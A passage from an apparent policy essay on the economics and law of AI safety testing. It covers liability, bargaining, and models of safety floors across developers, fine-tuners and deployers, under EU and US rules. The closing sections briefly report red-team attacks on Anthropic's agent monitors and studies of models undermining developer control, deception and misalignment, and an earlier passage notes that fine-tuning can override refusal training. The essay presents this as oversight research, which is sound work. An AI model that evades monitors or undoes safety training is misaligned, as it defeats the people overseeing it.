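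This all-or-nothing result comes from treating the test as a single purchase. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models deployers that choose how much checking to do, with each additional check costing more than the last. There, any deployer that bears less than the whole loss checks too little, and its checking falls to zero as its share of the loss falls to zero. When the choice is whether to buy a single test, a firm that bears only part of the loss may still buy it. The hospital bears only 60% of the loss, but it would run the fine-tuner's test if it could do so at the fine-tuner's cost.

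### The judgment-proof problem

Now suppose the fine-tuner has only $1 million in assets and no insurance. Like the application builder with $300,000 earlier, it can't lose more than it has, so the test saves it at most 2% of $1 million, or $20,000. Neither a $2 million cap nor removing the cap would make it test.

A party is "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full what a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and that care then increases with assets. Such a party also has little reason to buy insurance. If it has $30,000 and buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear.

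The problem is probably common among small AI firms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case, because the providers are often young companies with limited funds. There is also good evidence of the problem outside AI, in studies of environmental liability that Trout cites.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose no cap applies and a court would count the allergy test as part of proper care. Without the test, the fine-tuner has a 5% chance of losing its $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000. With the test, it owes nothing even though a 3% chance of harm remains, so the $40,000 test is worthwhile. But if the chance of harm without the test were 3% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be $30,000 and the fine-tuner would skip the test. The fine-tuner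 also can't be sure which tests a court would expect.

Trout describes another complication, raised by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a firm pays for a test and later goes bankrupt, it has spent money that its creditors would otherwise have taken, so the test's expected cost to the firm is a little lower. Under strict liability, with a 3% chance of an accident after testing, the discount is 3% of $40,000, or $1,200. Shavell noted that this matters less when accidents are rarer.

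A more serious objection, raised by Trout, is that the simple model leaves out future profits, so a firm can lose more than its current assets. If the fine-tuner expects another $1.5 million in profits that bankruptcy would end, it has $2.5 million at stake. Without a cap, the test would save it $50,000, so it would test. A start-up that expects to grow may therefore be more careful than its current assets alone would justify, while one about to run out of money has less reason to be careful.

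### Could the hospital pay the fine-tuner to test?

The best objection to this analysis is that the hospital could pay the fine-tuner to run the test. The test is worth $60,000 to the hospital. It costs the fine-tuner $40,000 but also saves it $500, so any price between $39,500 and $60,000 leaves both firms better off. At $50,000, the hospital gains $10,000 and the fine-tuner gains $10,500. If they make this deal, the liability cap affects who pays for the test but not whether it happens.

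The argument comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser's animals trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, keeping the steer costs $3 more. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the steer, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money by keeping the animal. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd is the same size under either rule. Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem. In the version Medema (2020) defends, rational parties who can bargain at no cost will use resources efficiently whoever held the rights at the start.

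Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the work meets its terms. The hospital and the fine-tuner have $20,500 to gain between them, so they won't make a deal that costs more than that to arrange. They may also have no contract with each other, in which case the hospital would have to pay the application builder, which would have to pay the fine-tuner, and each contract adds legal costs.

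A bargain is most likely when a large hospital deals directly with the fine-tuner, knows the test is possible, and can easily check the result. Paltseva and Ellingsen found in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that bargains between two parties were efficient in their model, whether or not the parties could refuse to negotiate.

Bargaining is also unnecessary inside a single firm because, as Coase pointed out, a manager can make the decision. If the hospital owned the fine-tuner, the combined organisation would bear $3,025,000 of the loss. The test would cost it $40,000 and save it $60,500, so it would run the test.

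#### When the quality of the test is hard to check

The hospital wants a test that finds omitted allergies, but the fine-tuner could take the $50,000, run a few easy cases for $5,000 and send a reassuring report. The hospital may be unable to tell which test it got, because most summarisers cause no serious accident in a given year anyway.

If a superficial test is worth nothing and the hospital thinks it has only a 50% chance of getting a proper one, it would pay no more than $30,000. That wouldn't cover the cost of a proper test, so there is no deal. To pay even the lowest price that covers the test, the hospital needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the fine-tuner will do it properly. It could hire an expert to check the work, but if the expert charges $25,000, the check would cost more than the whole gain from the deal.

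#### When outsiders bear the loss

The hospital will pay for testing only to reduce losses it expects to bear. Suppose many patients would never find out that the software contributed to their injuries, so the hospital would bear $1 million of the $5 million instead of $3 million. It would then pay at most $20,000 for the test, and the fine-tuner would refuse that amount. The test is still worth a total of $100,000 to everyone affected, but the patients can't make up the difference because nobody knows in advance which of them will be hurt, and most have never heard of the fine-tuner.

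### A test that fifty customers need

Bargaining is also difficult when one test would help many firms. Suppose 50 companies build medical products on the same base model. A $60,000 test of how reliably the model picks out allergies would be worth $5,000 to each company, or $250,000 in total. No company will buy the test alone, because it would spend $60,000 for a $5,000 benefit.

If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay $1,200 and gain a net $3,800. But if the developer would publish the result or correct the model for everyone, each customer does best by free-riding, because it gets the full $5,000 without paying as long as enough others pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because one customer's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can easily exclude those who don't pay.

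*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) studies this problem with a model in which people decide whether to join before any bargaining begins. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs prevent the efficient one.

For example, if 20 of the 50 customers join, each pays $3,000, but any one of them can leave and save that money because the other 19 will still buy the check. The group shrinks until each member's departure would put the purchase in doubt, which happens at 13. Each member then pays about $4,615 and gains about $385. If one more left, the remaining 12 would only break even and might not buy the check. So the 13 have a reason to stay unless joining costs each of them more than $385, and an hour or two of a lawyer's time could easily cost that much.

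Keeping the report private doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) examined goods that owners can withhold from people who don't pay. It found cases where bargaining failed even with clear property rights and no transaction costs, because some people did better by staying out at first and negotiating access later. A software company might likewise let others pay for the test and then offer $1,000 for a copy of the report.

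The developer is better placed to buy the check because it already deals with all 50 customers. It would gain if it could raise its fees by an average of more than $1,200 per customer, which is 24% of what the check is worth to them. It would also gain if the check reduced its own expected losses from the fault by more than $60,000 across all 50 products.

The developer still might not recover what it spends on safety. In Tsoy's model, it spends the money before negotiating fees with each customer separately, so no customer has to reimburse it. The customers would together be willing to pay for more safety, but negotiating separately doesn't produce that payment.

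### Inputs that often mislead

#### Unknown probabilities

Because nobody really knows that a test will cut the probability of harm by 2 percentage points, it is safer to calculate how large the cut must be for the test to pay for itself. This is the cost of the test divided by the loss the firm would bear if the harm occurred.

| Who pays for the test | Cost | Loss borne | Fall needed to break even |
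|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner, with its $25,000 cap | $40,000 | $25,000 | 160 points |
| Hospital, testing from outside | $150,000 | $3,000,000 | 5 points |
| Hospital, paying the fine-tuner $40,000 | $40,000 | $3,000,000 | 1.3 points |
| Everyone affected, together | $40,000 | $5,000,000 | 0.8 points |

A probability can't fall by 160 percentage points, so the capped fine-tuner would not gain from testing even if harm were certain and the test always prevented it. The conclusion that the hospital would not gain from its own test is also fairly safe, because that test would have to remove the entire 5% risk just to break even. The bargain is much more sensitive to the estimated fall in risk. If the true fall is 1 percentage point instead of 2, the test is worth only $30,000 to the hospital and the deal fails, although the test would still be worth its cost to everyone combined.

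To predict what a firm will do, the calculation must also use the firm's own beliefs. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many start-ups. If the true chance of a serious fault is 20% and a founder puts it at 2%, the founder will value the test at a tenth of its true worth.

#### Losses larger than any firm could pay

Even a very rich developer can be judgment proof in a catastrophe. Suppose a $1 million test would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The test has an expected benefit of $10 million, but a developer with $5 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $500,000, so it would not run the test.

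Trout examined which AI companies could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money from investors. These judgments are based on finances from mid-2025, and fast-growing companies may have far more to lose now.

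However, Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem with catastrophic risks, and asks whether the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. Trout thinks the race for market share matters more. Customers notice frequent errors, so fixing them wins business, but preventing a rare disaster gives a company little competitive advantage. *R* and *S* are therefore likely to add least where *D* is already too small. In Tsoy's model, the market gives some reward for safety, but the model doesn't include catastrophic risks.

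#### Knowledge that creates liability

The testing rule assumes that learning about a fault never hurts the firm. But if the fine-tuner finds a fault, fails to fix it and a patient then comes to harm, the test report is evidence that the fine-tuner knew. In the example, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.5%. Suppose a court would then refuse to apply the $25,000 cap, and the fine-tuner would lose its whole $1 million. The extra $975,000 adds $4,875 to its expected losses, nearly ten times the $500 the test saves it. The fine-tuner would refuse to run the test even if it were free, and the hospital would have to offer at least $44,375, instead of $39,500, to get it to test.

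Firms seem to respond to this danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and states that there is no reason to expect AI to be different.

A duty to publish results can discourage testing in a similar way. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad news can keep quiet. Customers become suspicious of its silence, but they can't tell whether it found a danger or never looked. Compulsory disclosure removes this option, so information is worth less to firms and they acquire less of it, though either rule can be better for society.

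In the model, the difference disappears under strict liability because customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. A patient harmed by a fine-tuner with $1 million in assets can't expect full compensation, so the result is of little help here.

Fear of liability can also lead to more testing than is worthwhile. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee considers harms that nobody could have known about until some customers had suffered them. A seller that is strictly liable for such harms may test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw the product before the public notices. Or it may test too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result.

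## Predicting how a rule on one firm changes testing by the others

A law that requires one firm to test may also change how much the other firms in the chain test. If the law makes an application builder responsible for catching faults, the developer of the base model might free-ride, testing less and leaving the builder to find what it misses. If the developer cuts back by more than the builder adds, the finished product will be less safe than it would be without the law.

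Two formal models predict how a rule on one firm changes testing by the others, and they give different answers. Neither uses data about real firms. An analyst can still use them by checking which of their differing assumptions hold for a particular product.

### A model in which a weak rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a chain of two firms in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer explains the work for general readers in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), using the example of software that summarises clinical notes.

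One firm is the base-model developer. The other, the "specialist", adapts the model for a particular use, so it combines the fine-tuner and the application builder. Events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer decides how safe to make the base model.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much safety to add.
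4. The product earns revenue, which the two firms share.

Either firm can walk away, in which case neither earns anything.

Safety is a single number that starts at zero. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the safety of the finished product, because customers pay more for a safer one. A firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the one before. If the developer brings safety to *x* and the specialist brings it to *y*, their profits are:

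developer: *δry* − *c*₀*x*²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*ry* − *c*₁(*y* − *x*)²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *δ* is the developer's share of revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the two firms' costs.

#### A worked example

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety then earns the specialist 0.5 and costs it twice the amount it has already added. The specialist therefore stops after adding 0.25, however much the developer added. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The finished product's safety is 0.50, and each firm's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

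Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the rule lets the developer stop doing safety work altogether. Without the rule, stopping would have been a mistake, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have earned 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product to 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because it earns 0.245 and spends 0.49² = 0.2401, for a profit of 0.0049. The developer also earns 0.245 and spends nothing. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than before.

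The table adds three other rules. All the figures hold the revenue split fixed at half each.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
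| Floor of 1 on the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.4142 | 0 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but other floors cause larger ones. In this example, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor just above 0.375 lowers the product almost to that level, a quarter below its level with no rule. If the floor is below 0.375, half the revenue from a barely compliant product is less than the 0.1875 the developer already makes, so the developer doesn't change what it does.

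The range of floors that backfire depends on the revenue split. If the developer received only 10% of revenue, the range would start at 0.475, because the developer would have little safety spending to cut. The firms might also renegotiate the split once they learn of the rule. In one version of the example, Laufer and colleagues let them choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer then takes about 88% of revenue and does nearly as much safety work as before (0.245), but the product's safety still ends up at 0.49.

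#### Why floors on both firms can help both

Both firms earn more with floors of 0.5 and 1, even though a rule only removes options, because the floor on the specialist makes its promise to reach 1 binding. Without the rule, the firms could in principle agree on those levels themselves. But once the developer had paid to reach 0.5, the specialist would make more by stopping at 0.75 (a profit of 0.3125) than by going on to 1 (0.25). The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it makes with no agreement, so it would not go to 0.5 in the first place. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a binding rule to both firms may help explain why some companies publicly ask for regulation.

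The last row of the table complicates the case for regulating both firms, because a floor of 1 on the specialist alone makes the product as safe as floors on both. With only that floor, the developer does the minimum that keeps the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit. Adding a floor on the developer leaves the specialist with some profit, which probably matters in practice, because a specialist that only breaks even may leave after the first bad month.

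A floor on the developer can also be too low to help. If the specialist must reach 0.49 and the developer must reach 0.2, the developer cuts its level from 0.25 to 0.2, and the product still ends up at 0.49.

#### How general the result is

The example is an instance of a theorem. If costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both firms receive some of the revenue, there is always a weak floor on the specialist that backfires. A weak floor is one set at or below the safety level the firms would reach without a rule.

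A later version of the paper lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and the theorem then needs another condition. Let *c*ₛ and *c*ₚ be a firm's costs for safety and performance, *rₛ* and *rₚ* what customers pay for each, and *i* the amount by which working on one makes the other more expensive. For both firms, the condition is:

*i* < the smallest of √(*c*ₛ*c*ₚ), *c*ₚ*rₛ*/*rₚ* and *c*ₛ*rₚ*/*rₛ*

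If this holds, both firms invest in some safety and some performance even without a rule. The condition makes sense because a floor can't reduce safety work that nobody was doing. A similar theorem says that floors slightly above the firms' existing levels raise both firms' profits, provided that *i* is not too far below zero either. If safety work already makes performance much cheaper, firms gain enough from it that floors may not raise their profits further.

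Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits. When they let the firms choose the split by bargaining, some floors backfired under all three standard bargaining rules they tried. They found no backfiring when a floor applied only to the developer. In some games where only the specialist had a floor, the developer worked only on performance and left all the safety work to the specialist.

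When the model is applied to testing, its most doubtful assumption is that one firm's safety work can replace another's. A specialist can't test for faults in the original training data, for instance. The developer could stop testing for those faults and the specialist would still pass, unless the regulator measured them. In that case, a developer that ignored them would have no compliant customers and earn nothing, so it would have a strong reason to keep testing. The model also assumes that a specialist can't make the product less safe, although some fine-tuning does. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effects of any existing law.

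### A model in which the same rule is harmless

Tsoy models one provider, the base-model developer, and several customers that compete with one another. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety and then negotiates an access fee with each customer separately. Each customer adds its own safety work, and finally they all decide how much to sell. Accidents cost the customers money through fines or damage to their reputations.

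Tsoy measures safety work by the number of examples a firm collects for safety training. The provider's examples are less relevant to any one customer, so *n* of them count as only *n*^*ρ*, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, for example, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much for a customer as 100 of its own.

Customers can buy examples at a constant price, and they stop when another one would no longer pay for itself. This gives every customer a target for the total, and it makes up whatever the provider leaves undone:

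customer's own work = target − *n*^*ρ*, or zero if the provider has already passed the target

Suppose the target is 1,000 and the provider's work counts as 400.

| Rule | Provider's work, as it counts for a customer | Customer's own work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Customers must reach 900 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Customers must reach 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Provider must reach 700 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

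A low minimum safety requirement for customers has no effect, while a high one makes the product safer. Tsoy proves that neither reduces the provider's investment. A minimum requirement for the provider doesn't improve safety until the provider's work alone exceeds the safety target, because until then customers cut their own work by the same amount. It can still save money, because the provider does once the work that each customer would otherwise repeat.

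Without a rule, the provider may do too little safety work because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If customers pay by subscription and bargaining power is equal, it gets half of that benefit. If *ρ* is also 0.5 and customers still do some of the safety work themselves, the provider collects only about a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's total profit.

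Competition pushes the customers the other way, because each can take sales from its rivals by making its product safer. The industry as a whole doesn't gain from those sales. Suppose there are five customers whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs halve whenever the number of examples doubles. Tsoy's formulas then give a target about one and a half times the level that would maximise the industry's profit. This isn't necessarily too much safety for the public, because industry profit leaves out any harm to patients that no firm pays for.

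In one extension, Tsoy transfers part of the customers' accident costs to the provider and lets the firms negotiate safety and fees together. Safety doesn't change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. This is the Coase argument again, and it depends on the same easy bargaining.

Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, and notes that a very strict rule could lead customers to stop using the AI model or drive its provider out of the market. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors that more training data would reduce, not catastrophic risks. The finding that weak downstream floors do no harm therefore can't be extended to a developer deciding how carefully to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

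### Why the models disagree

According to Tsoy, the backfiring result arises because Laufer and colleagues' model assumes quadratic costs and leaves out both competition and a detailed bargaining process. The cost assumption seems to matter most.

With quadratic costs, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however little the developer has done. If the developer stops work, an unregulated product drops to 0.25, so a floor of 0.49 forces the specialist to do extra work. The developer can take advantage of this. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, customers would respond to an idle provider by raising their own work from 600 to 1,000 with or without a rule, so a floor of 900 gives the provider no additional assurance.

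Competition changes the customers' target, but they still make up the difference between that target and what the provider has done. Bargaining doesn't remove the problem by itself, since weak floors still backfired when Laufer and colleagues let the firms negotiate their revenue split. The timing of the negotiations matters in Tsoy's model, where the firms negotiate after the provider has invested. A provider that leaves more work to its customers makes its model less valuable to them, so it has to accept lower fees, whereas it would lose nothing if the firms had agreed on a revenue share in advance.

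For a real product, the analyst can ask whether the downstream firm would make up the difference if the developer did less and no law required the firm to do so. The answer may vary by test. Suppose the developer of the notes summariser's base model did less work on picking out allergies. An application builder could probably collect more sample notes at a fairly steady cost until it was satisfied, as Tsoy assumes. Protection against instructions hidden in scanned letters might be closer to the quadratic case, because a builder that can't change the weights may find the first few filters easy to add and each further improvement much harder. The builder can do little about private text that the base model has memorised, however much it spends, so neither cost model fits well.

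The models have more in common than their headline results suggest. In both, a downstream floor above the level that firms already reach makes the product safer, as long as the firms stay in the market, and a floor on the developer alone never makes it less safe. They differ on weak floors that apply only downstream.

### Who has to test under current law

The floors in both models guarantee a level of safety, whereas most AI laws require a procedure, such as assessing a risk or following a published plan. Procedural rules are probably less likely to backfire. In the worked example, the developer could stop work only because it knew that the specialist would reach 0.49. It would have no such guarantee if the specialist only had to run some tests and keep the results. The models are therefore most useful for showing which layers a law covers or leaves out.

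#### The European Union

The EU AI Act divides its duties among several layers of firms. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to tell the firms that build on it what it can and can't do. The article doesn't specify any tests, and it exempts many free and open-source models from these documentation duties.

Article 55 adds requirements for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate and red-team such a model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. These are large-scale dangers such as help with chemical weapons or serious cyberattacks, so a developer could fully comply without checking whether its model omits allergies.

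Article 25 determines who is responsible when a product passes from one firm to another. A firm takes on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Those duties include testing the system before it goes on the market. The article also requires the provider to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement could be as valuable to an application builder as a testing duty on the developer, because it gives the builder grounds to request version numbers, test details or notice of known faults.

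If the notes summariser counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, it would be high-risk and the builder would have to test it. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the software and monitor how it performs, but would have no general duty to test it before use. If the summariser counted only as an administrative tool, it might fall outside the high-risk rules.

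The high-risk duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as these, and August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to August 2028 for regulated products and December 2027 for the other uses.

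#### The threshold for fine-tuners

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a fine-tuner becomes the Act's "provider" of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. The fine-tuner's duties then cover only its modification.

Very few fine-tuners will reach that threshold. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a fine-tuner would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Each fine-tuning run by Fraser and colleagues used about 37 million tokens, on a generous estimate of 500 per question-and-answer pair. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, yet those runs made the models less safe.

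The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms paperwork, but it doesn't measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

#### The United States

The main state laws on frontier AI apply to the largest base-model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks. Under the law, these are dangers such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law largely lets developers choose which tests to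 run.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks there too, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). All three laws require developers to report serious incidents.

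The federal executive branch has preferred voluntary testing. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order created a framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators and specified that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by early December. All three would set up evaluations of frontier AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because the proposals focus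 on frontier AI, they would mainly add duties for the layer that state laws already cover.

#### The layers without a testing duty

| Layer | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a very large model | Evaluate and red-team it for systemic risks | Publish a safety framework; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Developer of a smaller general-purpose model | Document its tests, unless exempt as open source | None |
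| Fine-tuner | None, unless it passes the computing threshold | None |
| Application builder | Test high-risk products, once the duty starts | None |
| Deployer | Monitor high-risk products in use, once the duty starts | None |

Other laws can fill some of these gaps. For example, the maker of a medical device may need evidence that the device works, whether or not it contains AI. But the AI laws don't require most fine-tuners and deployers to test, and the state laws don't require it of application builders either.

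For catastrophic risks, the American laws resemble a floor on the developer alone, which doesn't backfire in either model. But a fine-tuner may undo the developer's work without having to check whether it has. For an ordinary fault such as an omitted allergy, the EU rules are closer to a floor on the specialist alone, because only the builder has to test the summariser. Laufer and colleagues warn about this arrangement, which could backfire if builders would have tested to the required standard anyway and developers responded by doing less work on medical accuracy. There is no evidence yet that developers have done so, and the builder's duty to test hasn't taken effect.

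### Whether to regulate downstream developers

The main argument for regulating firms that modify models comes from Williams and colleagues, who argue that these firms can make rules on the original developer ineffective. A developer may train its model to refuse to help people acquire chemical weapons, and a downstream firm may then override that training. This can happen by accident. For example, a firm may improve a model for a legitimate purpose and also make it more useful to criminals. The original developer can't predict every modification, let alone test for it.

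Downstream firms know more about how people will use the product. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules should target uses and their effects instead of technical features, and should cover the whole chain of risk for a given use.

The practical objections are serious. As Williams and colleagues point out, downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the world and are growing in number, so a single set of duties would suit few of them. Many also lack the access or information needed to find the risks they create. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. The fine-tuner in the earlier example makes a profit of $300,000 a year, so a $40,000 test would take more than an eighth of it. For a developer covered by the state laws, the same test would cost less than 0.01% of revenue.

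The risk of backfiring is a reason to avoid only those downstream rules that are both weak and not paired with duties on the developer. In both models, a strong downstream rule makes the product safer.

A regulator could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting what others do to its model. OpenAI already does some of this when it checks models that customers fine-tune through its interface, but a developer that has released its weights would find this much harder. Williams and colleagues add that developers might respond by forbidding useful modifications, and that the regulator might not be able to act directly against a downstream firm when the developer's precautions fail. Voluntary guidance or clearer liability rules would be less burdensome but might not be enough.

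They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and making sure that any rules for upstream developers cover the risks of later modification. Governments would then monitor the downstream market and impose targeted duties on firms that could still raise risk unacceptably. This is sensible for catastrophic risks, where only a few models may be capable enough to matter. It is less helpful for the notes summariser, whose most likely faults depend on the medical training and the finished software. A regulator concerned with weapons might never notice those faults.

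The law could cover some of that gap with a narrower duty, requiring any firm that sells a fine-tuned model to repeat the original developer's main safety tests and give its customers the results. This would cover modifications that use far less computing than the threshold. But the fine-tuner could repeat the tests only if the developer had disclosed its prompts, scoring method and results in enough detail, and Chae and colleagues found that developers often don't. The law would therefore also need to require developers to disclose those details.

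## Comparing the prediction with the testing on record

If the prediction is right, testing should be missing where the firm able to run a test bears little of the loss the test would prevent. This is hard to check because most of the evidence comes from documents that firms chose to publish, and a firm may test without publishing. There is also far more evidence on the largest base-model developers than on deployers.

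### Base-model developers

Contracts usually leave a base-model developer with very little of the loss when a customer's product harms someone. If this were the only incentive, a developer would test for faults that would affect thousands of products or that customers would notice, and skip those confined to one use. It would also do too little about catastrophes, because no company could pay for the damage.

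In fact, the largest developers test a great deal, and catastrophic risks are one of the main things they test for. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards that cover catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model or product and what it found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has more than 60 pages on whether its models might pursue aims nobody intended (misalignment) and do serious harm as a result.

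Developers also let outsiders check their work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered the AI agents that the four companies use themselves. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision.

Some assessors now work inside the developers' offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, which led to California's lawsuit, but they could not query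 the model involved.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models and safeguards. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

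#### How much the assessors can see

Charnock and colleagues write that, until recently, outsiders mostly tested models through an external interface before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident did involve experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

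METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report show both the value and the limits of outside assessment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

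Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later and looked at how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had much greater access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. As a result, readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

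OpenAI's assessors seem to have less freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed the pilot in ways that may prevent a firm finding. But OpenAI agreed to let Apollo describe such limits publicly, so readers will at least know what the assessors couldn't examine.

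#### What the developers leave out

Nearly all of these assessments concern either the developer's own use of AI or the risk of catastrophe. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessors start with monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. These are sensible priorities, but an assessor could examine all three without learning that a model omits allergies from long patient records.

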